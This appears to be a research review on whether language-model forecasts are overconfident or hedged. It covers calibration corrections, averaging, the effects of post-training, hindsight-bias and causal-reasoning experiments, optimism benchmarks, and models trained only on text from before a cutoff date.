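The correction raises a forecast's odds to the power a. Values of a above 1 make forecasts more extreme, which helps an underconfident forecaster, and values below 1 move them towards 50%, which helps an overconfident one. The developers used a = √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work. It changes a forecast of 60% to 67% and 85% to 95%, but leaves 50% unchanged. On ForecastBench, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

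The paper also gives two examples of hedging. In one, the model was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It estimated 98%, then lowered this to 97% to allow for unknown risks, although its own reasoning that the record had stood for 14 years implied more than 99% for any one week. In the other, less convincing example, the model gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, and it did. But the index had risen in about 61% of past months, so 60% may have been a good forecast.

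A year later, a team that included one of the same researchers got the opposite result from the same correction. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied it to forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web, on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This is evidence against the idea that all language models hedge strongly. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 was overconfident, because a correction of this size would also overshoot if the forecasts were only slightly too cautious.

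The prompt probably doesn't explain the difference. It included a warning that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have made GPT-5.1 more cautious and the correction more useful.

### Why averaging makes forecasts cautious

Averaging is a better explanation. The *AIA Forecaster* correction took the average of ten runs as its input. Yuan and colleagues also describe their input as an average, but its score before correction is the same as a single run's.

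The average forecast from several runs can be too cautious even if each run is well calibrated. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two runs each find a different, independent clue that alone would raise the odds to 4 to 1. Each run forecasts 80%, so the average is also 80%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, and forecast 94%. Raising the odds of the average to the power √3 gives 92%, which is much closer to that forecast.

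Single runs have the opposite problem if they vary at random. If an event's true chance is 80% but a model says 65% half the time and 95% the other half, the variation adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to its expected Brier score. Averaging the runs removes this error, whereas making each run more extreme tends to magnify it. GPT-5.1's results fit this account, since averaging ten of its runs improved its score from 0.1517 to 0.1417, a far larger change than the correction made.

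Human forecasts show the same pattern. The *AIA Forecaster* paper found that moving the superforecasters' combined forecasts away from 50% improved them too, with the best results at a = 1.72. The paper says the models' hedging probably comes from post-training on human preferences, but it didn't test this, and superforecasters have had no such training. The best value for *AIA Forecaster* itself was higher, at 2.27, so averaging may not explain all of its hedging. Applying the correction to the ten-run average of GPT-5.1's forecasts would test this directly.

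According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, another system's forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics. The DBnomics forecasts came from a simple statistical method that matched past patterns in the data, without a language model, so only the Polymarket result is evidence about language models. Even there, the model had seen the market price. Platt scaling fitted to the system's own results produced no clear overall improvement with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

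These studies suggest that averaged forecasts are a poor way to test whether a model overstates how predictable events are. A model could be overconfident in every run, yet its averaged forecast could still look cautious.

### Toss-ups and near-certainties

The choice of questions can also change the apparent direction of the error. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. They compared each forecast with the market price at that moment, which the models couldn't see.

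When the price was between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten models had better Brier scores than the market. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a score 30% lower than the market's. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, all ten did much worse than the market. Claude's score was 69% higher than the market's, and the weakest model, Intellect-3, had a score 168% higher.

Moderate errors can produce such percentages. If a market correctly prices an event at 5%, its expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A forecaster who gives p instead adds (p − 0.05)² to the expected score. Claude's excess of 69% would then correspond to a typical distance of 18 points from the market, as if it had forecast 23% instead of 5%. For Intellect-3, the distance would be 28 points.

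A forecast of 23% for a 5% event is underconfident. A test made up mostly of nearly settled questions could therefore make a model look underconfident even if it was overconfident about open ones. Some of Claude's errors were probably larger than this average. Its forecasts differed from the market by more than 20 points in 81 of the 254 near-certain cases, and the market was usually right.

*TimeSeek* doesn't report calibration errors, so its results can't show whether the models were also overconfident on toss-ups. Its searches relied on a date filter, and leaked pages may have contributed to the models' success there.

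### High accuracy on live benchmarks

The latest results from live benchmarks are more informative about accuracy than about calibration. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from those forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026: What 11 analyses say* reported that professional forecasters remained ahead of the bots on the forecasting site Metaculus.

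Good accuracy limits how badly calibrated a forecaster can be. In the Murphy decomposition, resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so the reliability term can't exceed the Brier score itself. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had a Brier score of about 0.026 on ForecastBench's market questions, so its typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was at most √0.026, or about 16 percentage points.

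Forecasts within that limit could still be considerably overconfident. The limit also applies to a whole system that combined five runs, the market price and a calibration step, not to the model alone. A developer can build an accurate forecaster from an overconfident model by correcting its forecasts afterwards, just as Platt scaling corrects underconfidence.

### What post-training does to confidence

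Post-training is the strongest rival explanation for the overconfidence in KalshiBench, because all five models were assistants. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises the usual finding that training models to follow instructions and please human raters worsens their calibration. In the six pairs of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, most of the increase in calibration error came from this training, and the chat format added only 2.7 percentage points. They tested the models on knowledge questions, though, and the results may be different for forecasts.

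The same researchers found that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. This could matter for KalshiBench, where the models had to commit to "yes" or "no" before giving a number. In the Polymarket study, models were asked only for a probability.

Base models are trained with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. For these models, Nel is therefore wrong to suggest that ordinary language modelling also contributes to overconfidence by rewarding correct predictions without penalising misplaced confidence.

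The criticism does apply to some kinds of post-training. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that a reward for right answers alone doesn't distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess. Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states confidence c. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is q whatever the model says about its confidence. One remedy is to subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence:

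average reward = q − [q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²]

The slope of this reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), so the reward is highest when the model states c = q, its real chance of being right.

Training on forecasts can improve calibration. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a Qwen model by trial and error on about 2,100 forecasting questions reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any leading model in the comparison. The untrained model submitted forecasts for only 79% of the questions and the trained model for nearly all, so the two figures may not cover the same questions.

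Rewards can also make a model too cautious. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model only for outcomes may sometimes teach it to repeat base rates. Post-training could therefore turn the same base model into an overconfident, underconfident or well-calibrated assistant. Cho and Koshiyama found similarly mixed effects on estimates of whether plans would succeed.

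### Wording, reasoning and subject

Even without KalshiBench's ambiguity, small changes in a question can alter the forecast. Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 the opposite of each question, such as whether a candidate would fail to win rather than win. A consistent forecaster would get the same Brier score on both versions, because the two probabilities would add to 100%. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the opposites. The model had the same training text in both cases, so hindsight in that text can't by itself explain the difference.

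Sensitivity to wording may come partly from post-training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. The base version was already well calibrated on single phrasings, and averaging over several did little to improve its calibration.

Long reasoning may also cause overconfidence. Nel argues that it may reinforce a model's first guess, and points to GPT-5.2, which wrote far more than the other models and had the worst published calibration. The corrected figures weaken this argument, since Qwen's gap of 16.0 points is slightly larger than GPT-5.2's 14.8. The three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning still have the three largest gaps, but they come from different companies and had different post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect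 of reasoning. Testing one model with short and long reasoning on the same future events would be more informative. Lee and colleagues cite other work in which deeper reasoning worsened calibration.

Hindsight in text seems most likely for events such as disasters, but neither KalshiBench nor the Polymarket study concentrates on these. In the Wikipedia studies, the clearest change was in articles about disasters, which explained why something had gone wrong. Of KalshiBench's 300 questions, 83 were about sport, 55 about politics and 47 about entertainment. About half the later Polymarket questions fell into a miscellaneous category, and most of the rest concerned sport, cryptocurrency prices or the weather. A model could therefore have learned to exaggerate the warning signs of a bank failure and still give sensible odds on a football match.

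The subject categories are also too small to settle the matter. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.229. Such a large gap between two versions suggests that a few questions can determine a category's result.

### Evidence that would point to hindsight text

Platt scaling could help researchers separate these causes. For each kind of question, they could find the value of the scaling parameter *a* that gives a model's single-run forecasts the best score on new events. A value below 1 would mean that the forecasts were overconfident. If post-training were responsible, *a* should be lower for the assistant than for the base model, probably on many subjects. If hindsight text were responsible, *a* should already be below 1 for the base model, and it should be lowest on subjects where people write many explanations after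 a failure.

Company failures would make a better test than financial crises because enough happen in a year to provide a large sample. Weather forecasts could serve as a comparison, since people seldom write long explanations of why it rained on a given day. Researchers would have to ask the model for probabilities in the same way for both subjects and check that it had equally useful information about each.

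They could also test for exaggerated warning signs by stating the overall failure rate in every question and mentioning a sign, such as late payments to suppliers, in half of them. If the numbers were like those in the invented crisis example (a true probability of 18% and a forecast of 67%), 50 new cases with the sign would be enough to expose the error, because about 9 would fail, while the forecast implies 33 or 34.

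An assistant that exaggerated how well the sign predicts failure might have learned to do so in post-training, for instance because human raters preferred decisive explanations. Researchers would therefore need to find the same exaggeration in the base model, using the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations rather than percentages it writes out. They would also need to repeat the test with a sign that predicts failure equally well but that writers rarely mention afterwards. If hindsight text causes the exaggeration, it should be much larger for the commonly mentioned sign, whereas general overconfidence should affect both.

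## Do models overstate certainty when they explain causes or judge plans?

Models make human-like errors when they explain causes and judge plans, but the existing experiments can't show whether those errors come from hindsight in the training text. Most of these experiments don't measure certainty. The best-controlled test of hindsight bias in recent models found a small effect in the opposite direction.

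### Telling a model the outcome

Researchers can run a version of Fischhoff's test on a model by asking a question twice, with and without the outcome in the prompt.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. The model read how independent evaluators had described a quantity in words, then chose a percentage for the evaluators' estimate. One version of the prompt also gave the true value, which the evaluators hadn't known. A score of 0 means the true value made no difference, and a positive score means the answer moved towards it. For example, if the true value is 80% and the answer moves from 50% to 60%, the gap between them shrinks by a third, so the score is 0.33.

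That was also the average across the 20 models. Every model had a positive score, from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while random answers scored 0.01. This looks like human hindsight bias, but there are two other explanations. Competent evaluators tend to be roughly right, so the true value is legitimate evidence about what they estimated. A number in a prompt can also pull answers toward it even when it is irrelevant. In the same study, the models averaged 0.39 on an anchoring test that put an arbitrary number in the question.

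Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a better-controlled test on newer models, using 90 short everyday situations with two possible consequences each. In an invented example, a man drops a glass on a stone floor, and it either breaks or bounces. The model first gave the probability of each consequence. In a separate conversation, it was told that one of them had happened, then asked to ignore this and estimate the probability again "from the situation alone". Each consequence served as the reported outcome in turn. Hindsight bias would make the second probability of the reported consequence higher than the first.

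On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang tested at two reasoning settings, rated the reported outcome slightly less likely when told it had happened. The upper confidence limits for the change ranged from −0.3 to −2.4 percentage points. Students given a similar instruction in Fischhoff's second experiment rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher. Jhang had planned to test only for an increase, so the decrease is a weaker finding than the absence of hindsight bias.

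The models may have overcorrected when told to ignore the outcome. When Jhang removed that instruction but still asked for a prediction, Claude's estimates rose by 3.9 points, and Gemini's estimates at the higher setting rose by 0.9. Even then, Claude's estimates were probably no more than about 2 points above its original predictions.

The response format mattered about as much. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one raised Gemini's hindsight measure by 4.5 points at the higher setting, enough to cancel the reversal or turn it into a slight hindsight bias. In a simpler task, models were told that a consequence had happened and then gave its probability, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for several estimates in this task increased the average error by 10.7 points for gpt-oss-120b but reduced it by 4.2 points for Claude.

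Jhang's results are good evidence that these models can set aside an everyday outcome they have just read. They are weaker evidence about disasters, where the Wikipedia studies found the clearest bias. They also don't rule out overstated foreseeability, because a model that overstates it would give too high a probability in its first answer too. Subtracting one answer from the other would then remove the error that matters for forecasts.

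### Asking a copy that doesn't know

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) studied a problem related to hindsight. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with the person's race and gender either stated or left out. Each model's answers without those details showed how it would have decided if it hadn't known them.

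Asking the models to answer as if they didn't know a person's race and gender moved their answers further from the blind ones, which they gave without that information. For Qwen, stating race and gender typically changed the odds of "yes" by a factor of about 4. When Qwen was also told to answer as if it didn't know them, the difference from the blind answer grew to a factor of more than 200. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Factors this large may partly reflect how extreme the models' probabilities already were. The instruction did reduce some of the average bias towards particular groups, but it clearly didn't make the models answer as they would without the information.

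A better solution let the model send the question, without the biasing details, to a fresh copy of itself. Models mostly accepted the copy's answer but didn't always consult it. When prompted to say what they would have decided without knowing race or gender, GPT-4.1 used the copy 35% of the time and Qwen 8%.

The same method could hide an outcome that appears in a prompt or a search result, so it would help with the kind of test that Jhang ran. It wouldn't help with a backtest on events from before the model's cutoff, because the copy has the same weights and so keeps any outcome the model learned in training.

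### Case notes written after the diagnosis

Medical studies come closer to showing an effect of hindsight text, although the text is in the prompt rather than the training data. Doctors often write up a case once they know the diagnosis, and may select or phrase the details to fit it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared such text with a structured record of what was known when the patient arrived. Four models found the right diagnosis about 14 percentage points more often from benchmark-style case descriptions than from the structured record, and about 20 points more often from the history in the discharge notes.

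Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points everywhere but left both gaps unchanged. The advantage must therefore come from other wording or from the choice of details, as in the later Wikipedia article on Fukushima. The paper treats the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because prose can also contain legitimate details that a structured record leaves out.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tracked the models' probabilities as evidence arrived in 181 cases. Over the first three steps, the probability of the reference diagnosis rose by 30 points along the "hindsight path" and by 7.5 points along the "foresight path". This fits the idea that the choice of evidence can make an answer look much clearer. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a repeat of 30 cases didn't agree well with earlier measurements.

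These studies support the claim that models reach an answer more easily from an account written with hindsight, which is one step of the argument about training text. They don't establish the next step, that training on many such accounts makes a model overconfident about a new patient.

### Earlier events as causes

Explanations written after an event usually link it to something that happened before. A model trained on such explanations might come to treat any earlier event as a cause, as people do when they commit the post hoc fallacy.

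In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 infers causation from the order of events. They gave the model further training on sentences about invented events with names such as "event40" and "event28". The sentences described only the order of the events, for instance that one preceded the other. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to three statements: that the first event caused the second, that the second caused the first, and that neither caused the other.

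At first, the model learned only word order. When the training sentences always named the earlier event first, it picked the earlier event as the cause in 93% of tests that also named that event first, but in only 2% of tests that named it second. The pattern reversed when the training sentences instead read "Y followed X", which means the same as "X preceded Y".

Adding some sentences with the opposite order largely removed this tendency but exposed the post hoc fallacy. The model now inferred that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the 33% expected from guessing. This error increased with model size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

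Joshi and colleagues also looked for the source of the word-order habit in training text. They searched the Pile, a public corpus, for 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. When cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 61% of the time. This is a rare attempt to connect a causal error with a measurable feature of a corpus, but the feature is word order rather than hindsight. The Pile was only a stand-in for Llama 2's training text, which isn't public.

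The post hoc fallacy has no such explanation yet. Models committed it less often after further training that included explicit statements about which events did and didn't cause others, even for pairs of events that those statements didn't cover. People seldom write that two events were unrelated, so a shortage of such statements in ordinary text might be part of the cause. Nobody has tested this by changing the amount of retrospective writing in a corpus.

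### Stories told backwards

Models also have trouble with the order of events in ordinary prose. For *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used a model to help write about 2,500 short stories in which each event caused the next. In one, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. Some stories started with the first cause and others with the last effect. GPT-4o did well when the first cause came first and much worse when the last effect did, particularly in long stories, although people could recover the right order in 98% of a sample.

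A separate experiment used stories that contradicted what the model had learned in training. In one, a stressful job caused a lack of sleep, which made someone happier. The researchers also built narratives from causal claims on real web pages, and sorted the claims by whether GPT-4o rated them as typical. The table shows how often GPT-4o correctly answered whether one event caused another according to the text.

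| Narrative | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read from a causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, familiar causes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written, unfamiliar causes | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web text, familiar causes | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web text, unfamiliar causes | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model first listed all the causal links in the story, and the researchers took the answer from its list. The high scores mean GPT-4o could extract the unfamiliar causes but often did not use them when it answered directly. In the experiment with reversed stories, showing the model its own list alongside the story removed the benefit.

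This resembles the way a false date led models to apply a crisis story to data that didn't match it. However, a model could learn to prefer familiar causes without hindsight text. Most of what people write about lost sleep is true, and a model could learn it from medical research or from people describing their nights. The questions also had yes-or-no answers, so we can't tell from them whether the model was too certain.

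### Newer tests of causal judgement

No one seems to have repeated this exact experiment on models from 2026. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close, but it tests whether models can tell which event happened first, not which caused the other. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy was 28% when the text presented the events in reverse and 44% when it presented them in order. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models also did worse on reversed events. The effect wasn't significant for any of the four after controlling for the distance between sentences and the type of relation, though a different analysis found a significant effect for three of them. So it is unclear whether the old weakness persists or reversed passages are just harder.

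Several studies from 2025 found other shortcuts in causal judgement:

- *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and found that some identified causes less well when the effect came first.
- *CLEAR-3K* (2025) found that models take shared vocabulary as a sign that one statement explains another. Larger models recognised more of the valid explanations but also made this mistake more often.
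- *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) used a classic psychological task in which the data show no link between a supposed cause and an outcome. The models inferred one anyway.
- *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) gave models stories with a surprising ending and two possible causes. If the verb presented the earlier cause as finished rather than ongoing, models chose it much less often than people did, perhaps because they relied on typical storylines or had lost track of it.

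The third is the most relevant to forecasting, because a model that infers a link where the data show none would probably also overrate a warning sign. None of the four separates the effect of retrospective writing from other possible causes.

In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026), a model was shown how prices on prediction markets had changed and had to identify the news behind the changes. When the price of a contract on whether Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026 fell from 0.320 to 0.225, the model gave a responsibility score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. The model often chose the same article for other Ethereum contracts, whichever way their prices had moved, and this fall soon reversed.

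A person who knew that the price had fallen might make the same mistake. To test whether knowing about the fall caused it, researchers could show a model the article without the price and ask which way the market would move next. If the model predicted no change, the high score would reflect an explanation invented after the fact.

### Copying human biases

People also mistake sequence for cause, so models may have learned the error by imitation. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed that models can copy a human bias from a prompt. They gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstracts of three reviews of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The reviews estimated that losses weigh 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as much as gains. The models then accepted or rejected a series of bets. The degree of loss aversion reported in the abstract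 predicted the models' own, even though the text described loss aversion as a bias.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. Another of their experiments avoids this objection. The models read about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and learned that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so the choice doesn't show that people like Tenits more. The models still came to favour the currency that people had chosen.

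In these experiments, models imitated behaviour described in the prompt. The experiments do not show whether models acquire biases in the same way from training text. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found human-like logical errors in 38 models but did not determine whether the errors came from human reasoning in the training data or from post-training.

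### The chance of success and the chance of failure

For plans, the most detailed evidence comes from Cho and Koshiyama's OptimismBench, which contains 60 invented scenarios about subjects such as projects, business, health and exams. Its main measure, skew, is the sum of a model's separate estimates of success and failure, minus 100%. Fourteen of 16 models had a positive skew, from 4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had skews of −5.1 and −7.7. Cho and Koshiyama call models with a positive skew optimistic and those with a negative skew pessimistic.

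The separate averages suggest a different interpretation. The last row below combines the two answers into one estimate by averaging the stated chance of success with 100% minus the stated chance of failure.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 57.3% | 43.4% |
| Chance of failure | 55.8% | 48.9% |
| Sum | 113.1% | 92.3% |
| Combined chance of success | 50.8% | 47.3% |

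GPT-5.4-mini gave a probability above 50% both when asked about success and when asked about failure. This is closer to agreeing with the question than to optimism, as the paper partly acknowledges. The sums of the success and failure probabilities differ by about 21 points between the two models, but their combined estimates differ by only 3.5.

The skew can't show whether a model is too certain. A model that gave every plan a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would have a skew of zero, even if half the plans failed. The scenarios are invented, so there are no real outcomes to check the estimates against, which also undermines the paper's description of Claude's failure estimates as nearly accurate.

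The direction of the skew also depends on what the model is asked to rate. In a pilot with ten scenarios, seven models rated the importance of a plan's opportunities and risks, with skews from +16 to +42. When they instead rated how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting, six of the seven had skews between −13 and −69. A model can therefore rate a plan's prospects favorably and still advise against it.

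### Where the lean comes from

The base-model results in OptimismBench give little support to the idea that models simply absorbed optimism from human writing. If they had, base models should lean optimistic, but of the 11 tested, six had a positive skew and five a negative one, ranging from −33.7 for the smallest Llama to +16.1 for two Qwen models. Some of these figures are unreliable because the base models often failed to answer in the right format.

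Post-training changed the skew by large amounts. It lowered the skew for every Qwen pair, raised it for every Llama pair, and raised it by 53.5 points for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the direction varied because some developers reward truthfulness more and others reward helpfulness more, but they haven't tested this.

The results across languages are also evidence against simple imitation. Human writing is more positive in some languages than in others, but a model's skew hardly changed with the language of the question. The standard deviation of the skew was 1.5 points between languages for the same model and 7.2 points between models in the same language. The evidence therefore suggests that the main influence on the skew is post-training rather than imitation of human optimism or hindsight text.

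### One sentence of background

Another OptimismBench experiment is more relevant to overstated foreseeability, because it measures how much weight a model gives to a single sign. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of background to each scenario, such as "The founder has 10 years of industry experience" or "The founder has no prior startup experience". A favourable sentence raised the models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the favourable and unfavourable versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

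The size of this effect is easier to judge in odds. If the estimates were centred on 50%, a difference of 20.5 points would run from about 40% to 60%, so the odds of success would be about 2.3 times as high with the favourable sentence as with the unfavourable one. For 25.8 points, they would be about 2.9 times as high. An experienced founder may well have odds that much better, in which case the models were right to respond. The experiment has no data on real founders, so it can't show whether the models used the evidence sensibly or exaggerated its importance.

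Another test gave five models evidence in steps, all pointing the same way, so their probability estimates should have moved steadily in one direction. The estimates moved the wrong way in 27–47% of tests. Consistently exaggerating evidence wouldn't by itself cause these reversals, so part of the problem is inconsistent reasoning.

A warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points, only about a third of the model's 10-point skew.

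### Time and cost

OptimismBench elicits probabilities of success, but not schedules or budgets. A model might give a project a reasonable chance of finishing and still predict that it will take half the time it needs. People often underestimate how long their own tasks will take (the planning fallacy), and a model trained on their plans could do the same.

Hindsight text could have the opposite effect and make a model expect too many delays, because writers have more to say about a railway that opens years late than about one that opens on schedule. Explanations of the delay might also teach the model to give too much weight to signs such as a change of contractor. To measure the combined effect, researchers could ask the model for 80% ranges for the completion dates and costs of projects that finish after its cutoff. If the real figures fell outside those ranges much more than 20% of the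 time, the model would be overconfident. To see how much the retrospective writing itself changes the answer, researchers could compare forecasts based on a project's original plan with forecasts based on a later account of the project's troubles that leaves out the result.

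## Can different training remove the effect?

Different training can remove most outcome recall and improve a model's calibration. It is unknown whether it can remove overstated foreseeability, because no study seems to have compared models trained on contemporaneous and retrospective accounts of the same events. The most direct approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Methods that need less compute adjust an existing model's probabilities or train it further on forecasting questions with known answers.

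### A model for every year

In 2024, Drinkall and colleagues released one of the first series of dated-text models, with one model for each year from 2011 to 2022. They trained the models on news and Wikipedia, and rebuilt every Wikipedia page as it stood on December 31 of each year. The models were tiny, and they scored 25%, the same as guessing, on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the right continuation of an everyday scene.

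*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced the larger ChronoGPT models, which Arunkumar and colleagues used as controls. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) turned them into assistants. A model whose training data ends in 1999 can be tested on more than two decades of later events.

*DatedGPT* consists of twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. Its developers sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't describe anything that happened in 2016. For post-training, they had a modern model turn pages from each year into question-answer pairs. To exclude the modern model's knowledge, they kept only pairs whose words all came from the page or from a list of function words, such as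 conjunctions and pronouns.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. They trained it on web pages in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year. This takes less compute than training a new model from scratch for every cutoff, but each later copy has also had more training.

Kelly and colleagues say that models lose "very little" ability when trained without later text. Their 2024 model scored 72% on HellaSwag, close to the 76% scored by Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary Google model of similar size. But on easy school science questions it scored 54%, compared with 82% for Gemma. Its average over seven tests was 58.1%, about the same as a Gemma model a quarter of its size. The gap may be due to the amount and quality of training rather than the cutoff, but even the best yearly models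 are weak by current standards.

### What later text adds to stock predictions

*DatedGPT* includes a direct test of how much later text helps. The models labelled 61,290 company news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In one condition, each year's headlines went to a model whose training text ended the year before, so the model ending in 2017 labelled the 2018 headlines. In the other, all the headlines went to the 2024 model, whose training text covered almost the whole period.

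The researchers scored the labels as +1, −1 or 0 and measured how they related to the next day's share return, after allowing for the company and the date. The table shows how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher that return was when the label score was one standard deviation higher.

| Model | Cutoff the year before | 2024 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues' model, base | 29.6 | 32.7 |
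| Kelly and colleagues' model, post-trained | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| DatedGPT, post-trained | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| ChronoGPT, base | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ChronoGPT, post-trained | 5.8 | 0.0 |

In the two strongest rows, later text was associated with increases of 10% and 17%. ChronoGPT showed no increase, but it predicted poorly in both conditions. Post-training had a much larger effect than later text, and the effect was in opposite directions for the other two families.

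*DatedGPT* also reports a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for its post-trained model, which sounds as though later text nearly doubled the return. That figure comes from a different calculation. With s₁ for the label from the earlier model and s₂ for the label from the 2024 model, the researchers fitted

return = β₁s₁ + β₂(s₂ − s₁) + other terms

and took a positive β₂ as evidence of lookahead bias. But β₂ can be positive without any. Suppose the two models are equally good and make independent mistakes. The best prediction then gives both labels the same weight, a, and

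as₁ + as₂ = 2as₁ + a(s₂ − s₁)

so β₂ equals a, which is positive simply because two opinions are better than one. The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect. Even that could partly reflect a better model, since the 2024 version of DatedGPT also did somewhat better than the early versions on general language tests.

An effect of this size fits other results. He et al. found that a dated-text model traded about as well on news as leading ordinary models, and called lookahead bias in this task "modest". Kelly et al. also found that their models' portfolios performed close to those from models trained on all years. We would expect memory to help little in predicting next-day returns, because few people write about an ordinary day's move in one company's shares, whereas the outcome of an election is much easier to remember.

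None of this measures calibration, because a label of "good" has no probability attached. A model could sort headlines well and still be very overconfident about each one.

Training data with an early cutoff also still contains hindsight about events before the cutoff, such as explanations of the 2008 crisis. DatedGPT's data may contain more of it than usual, because its developers used the FineWeb-Edu filter, which raises the share of encyclopedia-style pages.

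### Later text in old books

A much earlier cutoff gives researchers more history to test a model on, but it is harder to enforce. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. Almost all of the text came from books in Harvard's libraries. To check the cutoff, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025.

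They asked several models trained on old text about 1,744 of these events, chosen because a modern model could answer correctly. Under the strict standard, a model had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. Under the relaxed standard, the detail was enough. The table gives the percentage of events that each post-trained model knew.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
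|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The leaks are rare. For TypewriterLM, 0.1% is a single event and 0.6% is about seven. But a model that recalls only 6% of the events its training text should cover would probably also fail to recall most of the later events that leaked into that text. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no events from after its cutoff because it recalls almost nothing from any period. The test is most informative for talkie, which recalled a third of the earlier events under the strict standard.

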